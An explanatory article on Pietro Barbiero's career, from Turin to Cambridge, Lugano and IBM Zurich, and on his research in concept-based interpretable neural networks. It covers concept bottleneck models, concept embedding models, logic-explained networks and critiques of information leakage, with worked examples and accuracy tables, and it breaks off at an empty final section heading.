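# Pietro Barbiero: career and research in concept-based explainable AI

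## Who is Pietro Barbiero, and how did his career lead from Turin to Cambridge and Zurich?

Pietro Barbiero is an Italian computer scientist at IBM Research in Zurich. He designs neural networks that base their answers on properties people can recognise and name, such as "red" or "has wings", so that a person can follow how the network reaches an answer and correct its mistakes. He comes from Turin, took his doctorate at the University of Cambridge in 2023, and worked at the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), in the Italian-speaking part of Switzerland, before joining IBM. In much of his research, he disputes the common belief in machine learning that making a model easier to understand must make it less accurate.

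In August 2026, he still listed IBM Research in Zurich as his affiliation on *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*. He wrote the paper alone, and it describes how to draw interpretable networks as diagrams that translate directly into code.

### Concepts, bottlenecks and interventions

An ordinary image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into long lists of numbers, and then into an answer, such as the name of a bird species. The numbers in between mean nothing to a reader. Barbiero's field tries to replace them with readable units called concepts.

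In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) start from how people explain "red", by saying the word or pointing at red things. Formally, a concept links the two by pairing a set of sentences, T, with a set of objects, M. M must contain every object for which all the sentences in T are true, and T must contain every sentence that is true of all the objects in M. Adding "has a crest" to "is red" makes the concept more specific, so fewer birds fall under it. A model can seldom determine from a photograph whether an object belongs to M, so it outputs a probability instead, such as a 0.9 probability that the object is red.

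Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model (CBM) in 2020. Barbiero divides networks of this kind into three parts. A backbone turns the input into a hidden representation z, a second part turns z into concept scores, and a third part turns the scores into an answer. In a CBM the score of concept k is

$$c_k = \sigma\left(\sum_d W_{kd}\, z_d\right)$$

where the weights W are learned from data and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. During training, people supply the correct concept labels along with the correct answers, and the training objective penalises the model for getting the concepts wrong. The last part is usually a simple weighted sum of the scores.

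Suppose such a model must determine whether a photograph shows a northern cardinal, a red bird with a crest. From two concepts, "red" and "crested", it has learned to compute 2 × red + 3 × crested − 3, which σ converts into a probability. A leaf hides part of the bird's head, so the model scores "red" at 0.9 but "crested" at only 0.2. The sum is −0.6, which gives a probability of about 35%, and the model classifies the bird as not a cardinal. A birdwatcher who can make out the crest behind the leaf sets "crested" to 1. The sum rises to 1.8 and the probability to about 86%, so the model now classifies the bird as a cardinal.

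That correction is a concept intervention. Barbiero and colleagues distinguish two uses of it. In a ground-truth intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value to correct a mistake, as the birdwatcher did. In a do-intervention, a term from the study of causation, someone sets the concept to a fixed value, whether or not it is true, and measures how much the answer changes to estimate how much the model depends on that concept.

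The CBM is interpretable by design because its structure lets a person trace the answer back to the scores. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that was not built to be understood. Many post-hoc methods rate each part of the input by its apparent influence on the output. Applied to the cardinal, such a method might highlight a patch around the head, and the reader would have to guess whether the network had responded to the crest, the beak or the leaf. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues argue more generally that a list of influential inputs need not reflect the mechanism the network uses, because an unconstrained network can combine its inputs in infinitely many ways that yield almost identical predictions. In his doctoral thesis, *Deep concept reasoning* (2023), Barbiero had already described post-hoc explanations as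 often inaccurate and misleading.

Barbiero points out that a CBM computes its concepts with the same operation as a sparse encoder, a tool that researchers use to pull readable features out of a finished model. The difference is that human labels shape a CBM's concepts from the start of training, whereas researchers using a sparse encoder work out what each feature means afterwards, with further data and labels.

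Post-hoc methods leave the original model unchanged, so it keeps its full accuracy, and they work on models that already exist. A CBM needs people to label concepts, and its bottleneck can lose information. If two species share every concept in the list, a CBM that predicts those concepts correctly can't tell them apart, however sharp the photograph is. Barbiero and colleagues describe this as the concepts carrying less information about the answer than the raw input does. This is the simplest way an accuracy-interpretability trade-off can arise, and Barbiero's doctoral work set out to overcome that trade-off.

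### Turin: mathematics, genes and small datasets

Barbiero took a first degree in computer science and then a master's in mathematics, according to *Pietro Barbiero*, a profile that the Cambridge neighbourhood of Eddington published on its website during the last year of his doctorate. He said in the profile that he chose mathematics because it applies to many problems, and he wanted to do something useful for society but did not yet know what.

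The profile does not name his university. The most likely candidate is the Politecnico di Torino, since he published with people who worked there. The Politecnico lists one of his papers on the page of a former lecturer in its department of control and computer engineering. However, a joint paper does not confirm that he took his degrees there.

While studying for his master's, he worked at Biolint, a start-up that applied machine learning to bacterial infections. According to Eddington, the aim was to build a system that would identify the right antibiotic for a particular case of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A better-targeted drug treats the patient more effectively and gives bacteria less opportunity to develop resistance.

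His publications start in 2017. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, shows two main groups of co-authors in the early years. With one group, which included Giansalvo Cirrincione and Eros Pasero, he worked on neural networks for biological data. Two papers from 2019 deal with identifying genes in colorectal cancer, one using supervised methods, which learn from labelled samples, and the other using unsupervised methods, which look for patterns without labels. In 2020, Cirrincione, Pasero, Barbiero and two colleagues published a neural network for hierarchical clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups and then subgroups.

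He studied coresets with the other group, Giovanni Squillero and Alberto Tonda. A coreset is a small subset of a dataset, chosen so that a classifier trained on it performs about as well as one trained on the whole dataset. Finding a good one is hard because there are so many possible subsets. The three used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, discard the poor ones, and vary and recombine the rest over many rounds. MaRDI's *Pietro Barbiero*, an entry in a German database of mathematical research, also lists an application to economics data.

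Selecting a few genes or representative examples differs from building an interpretable network but has a similar purpose, since a person can look through twenty examples but not twenty thousand. The word "interpretable" appears early in his work, in a paper that MaRDI dates to 2020 about generating "neural archetypes" for fast and interpretable decisions.

### Cambridge: from the digital patient to concepts

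Barbiero moved to Cambridge in 2020, during the Covid restrictions. His GitHub profile describes him as a research assistant and doctoral candidate at Clare College. His first research there was in medicine. In June 2020 he and Pietro Liò, a Cambridge professor who became his doctoral adviser, released a paper on a "computational patient" with diabetes and Covid-19. In September they and Ramón Viñas Torné released another on forecasting a patient's condition.

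Both belong to what he called the digital patient, or digital twin. His doctoral student page at the University of Cambridge described this as software that combines machine learning with mathematical models of the body to give an overview of a patient's present and future physiological state. He told Eddington that the aim was to represent the genome, as well as organs, cells and the blood that carries signals between them, and then study how a change in one organ's behaviour affects the rest of the body. Cost was an obstacle because, he said, each data sample cost about $100 and proper training would take millions of samples.

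By 2021 most of his papers were about explanation. He and several co-authors were building neural networks that produce logical rules to explain their outputs, and he maintained Deep Logic, a software package for this work. He placed the work within neural-symbolic AI, the attempt to combine the pattern recognition of neural networks with explicit reasoning. In the profile he compared existing neural networks to sensors, which respond to what they detect without reasoning about it.

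Barbiero combined the two interests in a project on the causes of conditions that often accompany Down's syndrome, such as accelerated ageing and obesity. According to Eddington, he wanted to translate what a model had learned from the data into human concepts, and then form hypotheses about how those concepts depend on one another. A prediction alone would not have been enough, because researchers who want to develop a treatment need to know which factors drive the disease. Barbiero was also collaborating with Tenyks, a Cambridge explainable AI start-up with roots in his department.

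His doctorate is from the University of Cambridge. The repository's record of his thesis, *Deep concept reasoning*, is dated 27 October 2023 and lists Liò as adviser. Mateja Jamnik, also of Cambridge, co-wrote many of his papers but is not listed as an adviser. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme supported the research. The thesis combines a formal theory of explainable AI with three kinds of concept-based network. Its aim, according to the subtitle, is to go "beyond the accuracy-interpretability trade-off".

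### Lugano and Zurich

His next post was at USI, whose main campus is in Lugano. The page *Pietro Barbiero*, on the site of a USI informatics research group, lists him as a former member but gives no dates or job title. He published with Martin Gjoreski, a USI researcher, in 2023, and from early 2024 regularly with both Gjoreski and Marc Langheinrich, a professor there. By August 2025, his papers listed IBM as his affiliation. These papers suggest that he held the USI post at some point between 2023 and the summer of 2025, though joint papers can begin before a job does and continue after it ends.

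At USI, Barbiero co-supervised Gabriele Dominici's doctorate on explainable AI for healthcare with Langheinrich and Gjoreski, having already helped supervise Dominici's master's research at Cambridge. The move also led him to new subjects. He wrote with USI researchers about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and about measuring well-being at work unobtrusively. He continued his main research on concept-based models, now paying more attention to where they fail.

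*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, from August 2025, gives Barbiero's affiliation as IBM Research in Switzerland. Its funding statement lists each author's support separately and attributes Barbiero's to the Swiss National Science Foundation's project IMAGINE, number 224226. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledged the same project in a June 2026 paper. Neither paper describes the grant as a fellowship or gives its duration.

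IBM Research lists four conference papers by him from 2025. Three continue the work on concept-based models, and the fourth concerns compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The same list includes "Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning", a tutorial he and Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga presented at AAAI 2026, a large general AI conference. Earlier, in August 2024, he was one of eight editors of the proceedings of a workshop on human-interpretable AI in Barcelona.

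### Collaborators

Barbiero seldom publishes alone, and several of his co-authors have kept working with him through changes of city and employer. He has worked longest with Gabriele Ciravegna. Their first joint paper, a 2017 work with Cirrincione, Squillero and Tonda, was about clustering networks, and they moved into explainable AI at about the same time. According to his speaker biography for We Make Future, a technology event, Ciravegna finished a doctorate under Marco Gori in 2022 and held two postdoctoral fellowships, at Université Côte d'Azur and the Politecnico di Torino. He now works at the AI laboratory of the Intesa Sanpaolo Innovation Center, part of an Italian banking group.

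Gori also co-authored the papers on logical explanations that began to appear in 2021. Francesco Giannini, now at the University of Pisa, joined the collaboration that year, working on a software library for those networks. His background in logic shows in much of the later work, including attempts to describe explanations with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them.

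The rest of Barbiero's current group of collaborators came together in 2022. Jamnik's first paper with him, in July, was about concepts in graph neural networks, which process data arranged as nodes and links. In September, Barbiero, Jamnik, Espinosa Zarlenga, Giuseppe Marra and eight others released the first version of their paper on concept embedding models, one of the main results of his doctoral years. Jamnik remains at Cambridge, and Marra is at KU Leuven in Belgium. Espinosa Zarlenga was still at Cambridge in August 2025 but had moved to a junior research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, by June 2026.

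Liò and Barbiero began working together on the computational patient in 2020 and continued after Barbiero's doctorate. dblp lists a joint 2025 article on using handwriting and drawing tasks and explainable models to assess psychological well-being. Barbiero's theoretical papers have also brought in collaborators from further afield, including Filippo Bonchi of the University of Pisa and Ruggero Noris of the Institute of Physics of the Czech Academy of Sciences, who co-wrote *The Standard Interpretable Model* with him. The theory in that paper takes its central idea, symmetry, from physics.

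## What did he and his co-authors build during his Cambridge doctorate?

Between 2021 and 2023, Barbiero and his co-authors published the three kinds of neural network that appear in his thesis. They designed Logic Explained Networks to replace vague post-hoc explanations with exact formulas. They designed Concept Embedding Models to recover the accuracy that a concept bottleneck model (CBM) loses at its bottleneck, and the Deep Concept Reasoner to restore the readability lost in Concept Embedding Models.

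*Deep concept reasoning* sets out its theory of explainable AI before it turns to the networks. The theory uses category theory to express the field's basic notions and processes as abstract structures, leaving out the details of particular networks. Barbiero wanted a shared theory because he thought that without one, researchers pose badly formed questions and rediscover one another's ideas.

### Reading a formula off a network

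A post-hoc ranking of inputs doesn't show how the model combines them. If "red" and "crested" top the list, a birdwatcher still can't tell whether the model requires both or only one to identify a cardinal. In *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), Gabriele Ciravegna, Barbiero, Francesco Giannini and colleagues proposed networks that take concepts as inputs and whose behaviour can be written as a logical formula, such as "red AND crested ↔ cardinal". The three named researchers contributed equally to the paper. Such a network can classify data directly, work on top of another network that predicts concepts from pixels, or imitate an opaque classifier to explain it. The formula can also expose a fault in the training data. If a network yields "snow AND tree ↔ wolf", the wolves in its training photographs probably stood in snowy woods.

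Barbiero was first author of the entropy-based version, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) described in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*. An earlier design, the ψ network, produced formulas by deleting many of its connections, which reduced its accuracy. The entropy-based network makes the concepts compete instead. For each class, it adds up the absolute values of the weights that leave concept j. The sum, γ, measures how strongly the network relies on that concept, and the network converts these sums into shares:

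$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

The user chooses the temperature τ, and a low value concentrates relevance on the strongest concepts. The network then divides each concept's share of relevance by the largest share and multiplies the concept's score by the result.

Suppose "red", "crested" and "long-tailed" have sums of 3, 3 and 0, and τ is 1. Their shares are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Dividing each by the largest share gives 1, 1 and 0.05, so "long-tailed" hardly affects the answer. Training also penalises the entropy of the shares, −Σ α log α, which is zero when one concept has all the relevance and highest when all concepts matter equally. Here it is 0.79, against 1.10 for three equal shares. The penalty pushes the network towards using fewer concepts, while the usual training objective keeps it accurate.

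To extract the formula, the researchers run a dataset through the trained network. They round each concept score and each output to 0 or 1 and drop the concepts whose rescaled relevance is below 0.5, which gives a truth table. A row in which "red", "crested" and the output are all 1 becomes "red AND crested", and the researchers join the rows with a positive output by OR. They add rows in order of how many examples they cover, and stop when another row no longer improves accuracy on validation data.

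Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: predicting whether intensive care patients recover (the MIMIC-II dataset), whether a country is an electoral democracy (V-Dem), whether a handwritten digit is odd or even (MNIST), and which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to (CUB).

| Accuracy (%) | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Ordinary neural network | Random forest |
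|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05 | 77.53 | 77.81 | 78.88 |
| V-Dem | 94.51 | 85.61 | 94.53 | 93.08 |
| MNIST odd/even | 99.81 | 99.75 | 99.72 | 99.96 |
| CUB | 92.95 | 81.62 | 93.10 | 91.88 |

The network was about as accurate as the opaque models and clearly more accurate than the decision tree on two tasks. But the researchers had limited the height of the trees to keep their rules comparable in length, which may have made the trees less accurate. They measured a formula's length by its number of terms and assumed a layperson can handle about nine at most. The network's formulas were far shorter than the rules from decision trees and from Bayesian rule lists, another readable method, and almost as accurate. On the digits, the network was the only method to recover the correct definition, that a digit is odd when it is exactly one of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

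The formula only approximates the network. Their answers matched on more than 90% of test cases in three tasks but on only 79% in intensive care, so the formula gave a different answer from the network for about one patient in five. The choice of concepts also varied when the researchers retrained on different parts of the data, with a consistency score of 46% on V-Dem, compared with 72% for decision trees.

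### Two vectors for each concept

A logic formula can't make up for concepts that carry too little information about the answer. An existing remedy, the hybrid CBM, added unlabelled neurons alongside the concept scores. This recovered the lost accuracy, but correcting a concept had little effect on the answer. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues tried to get both accuracy and effective corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

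A Concept Embedding Model (CEM) computes two vectors for every concept from the input. One, c⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, c⁻, represents it as absent. A scoring function reads both and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors into one concept embedding:

$$c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

The last layer receives the embeddings of all the concepts and computes the answer from them.

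For the photograph of the cardinal with a leaf over its crest, a model that uses only the concept "crested" might compute c⁺ = (2, 1), c⁻ = (−1, 0.5) and p = 0.1. The concept's embedding is then the mixture 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (−1, 0.5) = (−0.7, 0.55). If the last layer adds the two numbers and subtracts 1, the result is −1.15, which gives a probability of about 24% that the bird is a cardinal. If a birdwatcher can make out the crest and sets p to 1, the embedding becomes (2, 1), the result rises to 2 and the probability rises to about 88%. This correction replaces the whole vector, whereas in a CBM it would change a single number.

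To prepare the model for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated them during training by replacing each concept's p with its true label 25% of the time. When p is replaced, feedback from the final answer adjusts only the vector that matches the true label.

They compared the model with a CBM, a hybrid CBM and a network trained without concept labels. Three of the five datasets were artificial. In XOR, the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is true, and in Dot, the concepts give only partial information about the answer. On the third, Trigonometry, all four models scored between 98% and 99%, so it is not in the table. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, eight facial attributes determined the answer, but the models received labels for only six.

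| Accuracy (%) | No concept labels | CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.33 | 51.42 | 99.23 | 99.17 |
| Dot | 97.57 | 48.17 | 96.67 | 97.13 |
| CUB | 73.41 | 72.98 | 70.70 | 77.11 |
| CelebA | 26.80 | 25.07 | 30.24 | 30.63 |

The XOR result exaggerates the cost of a bottleneck. The two concepts determine the answer completely, and the CBM failed because its last layer could only compute a weighted sum, which can't represent XOR. Dot and CelebA are better evidence, since there the concepts really are insufficient. (The CUB figures aren't comparable with the 93% in the earlier table, because the ordinary networks in the two papers also differ by about 20 points.)

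In the intervention tests, the hybrid CBM barely responded to corrections, while the CEM improved markedly. On CelebA, the CEM beat the CBMs by a wide margin. On CUB, where the labelled concepts describe the species much more fully, most of the CBMs responded better than the CEM to correct interventions, but the CEM was less sensitive to a few incorrect ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that even the "wrong" vector carried useful information about the answer. Later critics used this observation against the model.

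### A rule for each input

In the next paper, *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) began by acknowledging that models built on concept embeddings, as in the previous paper, are "not completely interpretable". The model may represent "yellow" as a vector beginning 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, and because none of those numbers means anything on its own, a simple last layer that takes them as inputs doesn't make the model fully interpretable. Barbiero, listed first, shared equal credit with Ciravegna, Giannini and Giuseppe Marra for the paper, which appeared at ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

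Their Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) uses the embeddings only to build a rule, then applies the rule to the readable concept scores. For each class, one small network determines whether a concept is relevant, and another determines whether it should appear as it is or negated. The model then evaluates the rule with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. The value of "not x" is 1 − x, and statements joined by AND take the lowest value among them.

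The paper uses a banana as an example. Suppose a piece of fruit scores 0.8 for "soft", 0.2 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow". The networks mark "soft" as irrelevant, "round" as relevant and negated, and "yellow" as relevant and not negated, so the rule is "not round AND yellow". An irrelevant concept counts as 1, so it doesn't affect the minimum. "Not round" is 0.8 and "yellow" is 0.9, so the score for "banana" is 0.8. If a person corrects "round" to 1 and the rule stays the same, "not round" and the score for "banana" both fall to 0.

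In the original tests, DCR outperformed readable models by up to 25% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates classes. The largest gains came on Dot and on a version of CelebA in which the concepts available at test time only partly matched those used in training. On MNIST-Addition, which involves adding two handwritten digits without labels for the individual digits, DCR reached 97.4% accuracy. Four systems given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. DCR learned without those rules that a sum of 17 means a 9 and an 8, in either order. On a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, many of its rules included chemical groups known to be harmful.

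DCR's rules also helped to locate errors. In the XOR data, one apparent mistake was due to a wrong label, and the rule was right. But DCR writes a new rule for every input, so a single rule doesn't show how the model behaves in general. Barbiero and colleagues could combine the rules into an overall formula for each class, but acknowledged that it might not match the model's reasoning exactly.

### Does the accuracy come from the concepts?

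In the 2022 paper, the researchers claimed that CEMs go beyond the accuracy-interpretability trade-off. Their evidence was a chart that plotted accuracy against a "concept alignment score". To compute the score, they grouped images by their vectors for one concept and checked whether the images in each group shared the same true label. A vector that lacks the concept scores badly, but one that contains a lot of other information along with the concept can still score very well.

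On CUB, the network without concept labels scored 82.1, slightly above the CBM's 80.8. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that this was because many CUB concepts occur only in certain species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept. If so, a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that a person can understand the model.

The rest of such a vector's content may be leakage, information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning. Suppose the model from the earlier example receives a photograph of a tufted titmouse, a grey bird with a crest, and computes c⁺ = (0.5, 0.2). If p is 1 for both birds, a person reads "crested" in each case, yet the last layer gives an 88% probability of "cardinal" for the earlier bird and 43% for the titmouse. Since the crest scores are the same, the difference comes from unlabelled details in the vectors. A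 CBM can leak too, because scores of 0.97 and 0.83 both mean "crested" but may contain different information about the species.

A residual, or sidechannel, carries such information outside the concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts sidechannels as a source of leakage.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured leakage with information theory. For concept i they calculate

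$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H(y)* is the initial uncertainty about the answer *y*. Knowing whether a bird truly has a crest narrows down its species. If the model's crest score narrows it down further, the excess is leakage. On all eight benchmarks tested, CBMs with higher leakage had worse results after interventions.

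They couldn't apply this formula to a CEM's vectors because estimates of mutual information for vectors and for single labels aren't comparable, so they compared CEMs with one another. Accuracy in predicting the answer rose with how much information the vectors held about it, but not with concept accuracy. Putting more weight on the concept labels in training reduces leakage in a CBM, up to a point, but in CEMs it increased the information each vector held about other concepts.

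Parisini and colleagues also questioned what the intervention results mean. Simulated corrections during training can lead a CEM to put more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the true label. A correction then helps partly because it selects the more informative vector. They found this effect on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. They concluded that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability and may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

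A CEM trained on CUB with up to 90% of the concepts removed keeps almost all its accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took this to mean that the model needs fewer expensive labels, but Parisini and colleagues saw it as a sign that the accuracy doesn't depend on the concepts.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared a CEM and a CBM directly on the leakage measure above. The CEM scored 0.098 and the CBM 0.052, though from a single training run. In the same test, another model, ECBM, scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low score isn't enough.

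Marra, who co-authored the CEM and DCR papers, later helped measure how much these models rely on sidechannels. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) ran each model twice, once normally and once with the sidechannel's content made independent of the input, and counted how often the two answers agreed. Models trained only for accuracy, including CEM and DCR, had low agreement. CEMs had low agreement even on MNIST-Addition, where the digits alone determine the sum.

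In DCR, the sidechannel is the rule itself. A person can read the rule, but the network that generates it has access to the embeddings and could use them to produce a rule that gives the right answer. If the rule can't depend on the embeddings, DCR can only represent simple relationships between concepts and answers. On MNIST-Addition, DCR was accurate only when it depended on the sidechannel.

Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for relying on the sidechannel. A CEM trained with this penalty could add digits accurately from the concepts alone. On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, relying less on the sidechannel lowered accuracy. The trade-off can therefore disappear when the concepts are sufficient and the last part of the model is flexible enough to use them, but CEMs were designed mainly for cases where the concepts are insufficient.

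Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) showed in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that whether CUB's concepts are complete, as they had seemed to be, depends on which labels one uses. The usual version of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, so a bird whose legs are out of view can still have a label for leg colour. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. Since each species has its own combination of labels, a model that recognises the species can get every concept right without detecting any of them.

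The auditors trained classifiers on the annotations of individual photographs, without access to the images. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, about half the CEM's 77%. This is only a rough ceiling, since a single person annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels can't record the degree to which a property is present. Other tests showed that some of the extra information about the species was in the embeddings, so a CEM's answers couldn't be reconstructed from its concept scores. The concept scores also contained more information than they should. When the auditors restricted a model to small patches of the image, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%.

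In Saralajew and colleagues' summary, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage isn't always harmful. When the concepts are incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, provided it is properly localised. The auditors agree, and don't treat every gain in accuracy as a defect. But they argue that judging whether leakage is harmless requires knowing where the information comes from, which the usual accuracy figures don't show. When they covered the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the CEM's score for that concept barely changed, so a high score for "red wing" is poor evidence that the model responded to the wing.

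## Which weaknesses of concept-based models has he worked on in Switzerland?

Since moving to Switzerland, Barbiero has worked mainly on weaknesses in concept-based models, including models he had helped to design. A Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) generates a new rule for every input, so nobody can read all its rules in advance. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) does not account for how one concept affects another. Correcting the concepts predicted by a Concept Embedding Model (CEM) can stop helping when a photograph is noisy. All of these models also need concept labels, which are expensive. Other researchers led most of the papers on these problems, with Barbiero as a co-author.

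### Checking the rules before use

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describes the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which learns a limited set of rules during training and afterwards can only choose among them. David Debot of KU Leuven led the work, and Barbiero co-wrote it while at USI. In each rule, a concept must be present, must be absent or is irrelevant. For each photograph, one network predicts the concepts and another selects a rule, which the model then applies to the predicted concepts.

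Suppose a CMR has learned two rules for the northern cardinal: "red AND crested", which fits the male, and "brown AND crested", which fits the female. If s₁ and s₂ stand for selecting the first or the second rule, one formula describes every answer the model can give:

$$(s_1 \oplus s_2) \land \big(\text{cardinal} \Leftrightarrow (s_1 \land \text{red} \land \text{crested}) \lor (s_2 \land \text{brown} \land \text{crested})\big)$$

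The sign ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. A program can check all the combinations without any photographs. It would confirm that the model never predicts "cardinal" for a bird it classifies as crestless, whichever rule it selects. It would reject the claim that every bird the model classifies as a cardinal is red, because the second rule allows a brown one. DCR can't be checked this way, because it might produce "red AND crested" for a thousand photographs and "red AND NOT crested" for the next.

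The guarantee covers only the step from concepts to the answer. If the model misidentifies a leaf as a crest, it can classify a crestless bird as a cardinal without breaking any rule.

As in DCR, the rule can act as a sidechannel. Debot and colleagues prove that a CMR needs only three rules to match any yes-or-no classifier: an empty rule that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. The network that selects the rule could produce any answer for any bird by switching between these, and the rules would not explain the answer.

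To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the examples they apply to. A rule's score is found by multiplying one factor per concept, which is 1 if the rule matches the example, 0.5 if it leaves the concept out and 0 if it contradicts the example. For a red, crested, long-tailed cardinal, a rule requiring all three properties scores 1, "red AND crested" scores 0.5 and the empty rule scores 0.125. If the same rule must also cover short-tailed cardinals, requiring a long tail scores 0 on those birds, so training favours "red AND crested". The reward applies only when the correct answer is yes, so a rule that the model selects to answer no may bear little resemblance to the bird.

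Debot and colleagues compared CMR with its predecessors on several tasks. They rounded every concept score to 0 or 1 so that the scores couldn't leak extra information. Four of the tasks appear below. In the second, they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1.

| Accuracy (%) | CMR | CEM | DCR | CBM with a neural network as its last part | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 97.25 | 92.44 | 90.70 | 97.41 | 83.26 |
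| Adding, two concepts removed | 94.65 | 92.94 | 92.24 | 72.51 | 83.26 |
| CelebA (faces) | 63.17 | 65.44 | 35.65 | 50.29 | 65.33 |
| CEBaB (written reviews) | 85.14 | 83.30 | 67.30 | 83.70 | 88.67 |

CMR stayed within about four points of the ordinary network or beat it, and it stayed accurate where missing concepts hurt the CBM. In those cases some of its accuracy must come from the rule selector, since the concepts alone don't contain enough information. No model did well on photographs of ten bird species. CMR scored 60 and the ordinary network scored 64, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

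The properties the researchers verified were simple. In digit addition, no rule requires two different digits in the same image, and on CelebA the model never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald. People can also edit the rules. In one experiment, the researchers gave CMR too little room to learn every correct rule for addition, then added some by hand halfway through training. After that, the rules it had learned became correct in every run.

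Debot and colleagues left safety-critical uses for later work, as well as selecting among linear models instead of logical rules. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) applies the "mixture of experts" design to concept-based models. This machine learning design divides the work among several predictors.

### Following causes

A CBM treats concepts as independent of one another and as direct causes of the answer. If it sets insurance premiums from "smoker" and "poor health", correcting "smoker" to yes doesn't change the score for "poor health". *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns how its concepts depend on one another. Gabriele Dominici and Barbiero, who was then at USI, contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference.

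The model holds two copies of every variable, which includes each concept and the answer. It predicts each variable in the second set from the first set's copies of the other variables. A matrix of learned weights records how strongly each variable depends on each of the others. Training removes weak links and penalises loops, so that influence runs in one direction through a graph. A user can then trace an answer back through the graph, and correcting one concept also updates the concepts that depend on it.

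This graph shows causes within the model's reasoning, which may not be causes in the world. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer, then infers a heart attack from smoking. The first inference reverses the biological order of cause and effect, but a user who wants to know what would change the model's answer needs the order the model uses. On CelebA, the model predicted "wearing lipstick" directly from "attractive", which reflects known biases in that dataset.

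Accuracy across all the variables was slightly lower than in an ordinary network, by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points on the four datasets tested. On CelebA, correcting seven groups of concepts raised accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 percentage points. The CBM and the CEM needed corrections to all their concepts for a similar gain.

The researchers also tested whether a user could stop one concept from influencing another, for example to remove a bias. They fixed the values of the concepts in between, changed the first concept, and measured how much of its original effect remained. In the causal model, no effect remained on any dataset. On CelebA, about 98% of the effect remained in the CBM, and in the CEM it grew to 106%.

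That zero follows from the design, because fixing a concept cuts every link leading into it. The test also changes a concept's value without changing the photograph. The model computes the vectors for its other concepts from the same photograph, so information about the blocked concept could still reach the answer through those vectors.

Barbiero was also first author of *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). According to Dominici and colleagues, its method requires someone to supply the relations between concepts in advance.

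*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) went further and tried to match the graph to causes in the world. Giovanni De Felice of USI, Arianna Casanova Flores of the University of Liechtenstein and Francesco De Santis of the Politecnico di Torino contributed equally to the paper, and Barbiero, by then at IBM, was a co-author. An algorithm first searches the data for links between concepts. It leaves some links without a direction, because data alone often can't show which of two linked concepts is the cause. A large language model, supplied with relevant documents, then gives each of these links a direction or deletes it. The researchers query the model ten times and keep the most frequent answer.

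They tested the method on data generated from known graphs. In Sachs, a network of proteins with 17 true links, the language model reduced the number of wrong links from 17 to 7. In Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network with 66 true links, the number stayed at 22. These networks have been standard examples for decades, so some of them may have been in the language model's training data, and the improvement on Sachs may not carry over to a new scientific problem.

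Another test used coloured digits. In the training images every odd digit was green, and in the test images every even digit was. All the models, including the new one, learned the false connection and failed at first. The language model had deleted the link from colour to parity (whether a digit is odd or even) from the causal graph. Because of this, once the researchers corrected the digit concept, the new model reached about 90% accuracy on parity, the largest improvement of any model tested. De Felice and colleagues warn that the part of the network that reads the image can still fail on unfamiliar data.

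### Corrections on unfamiliar images

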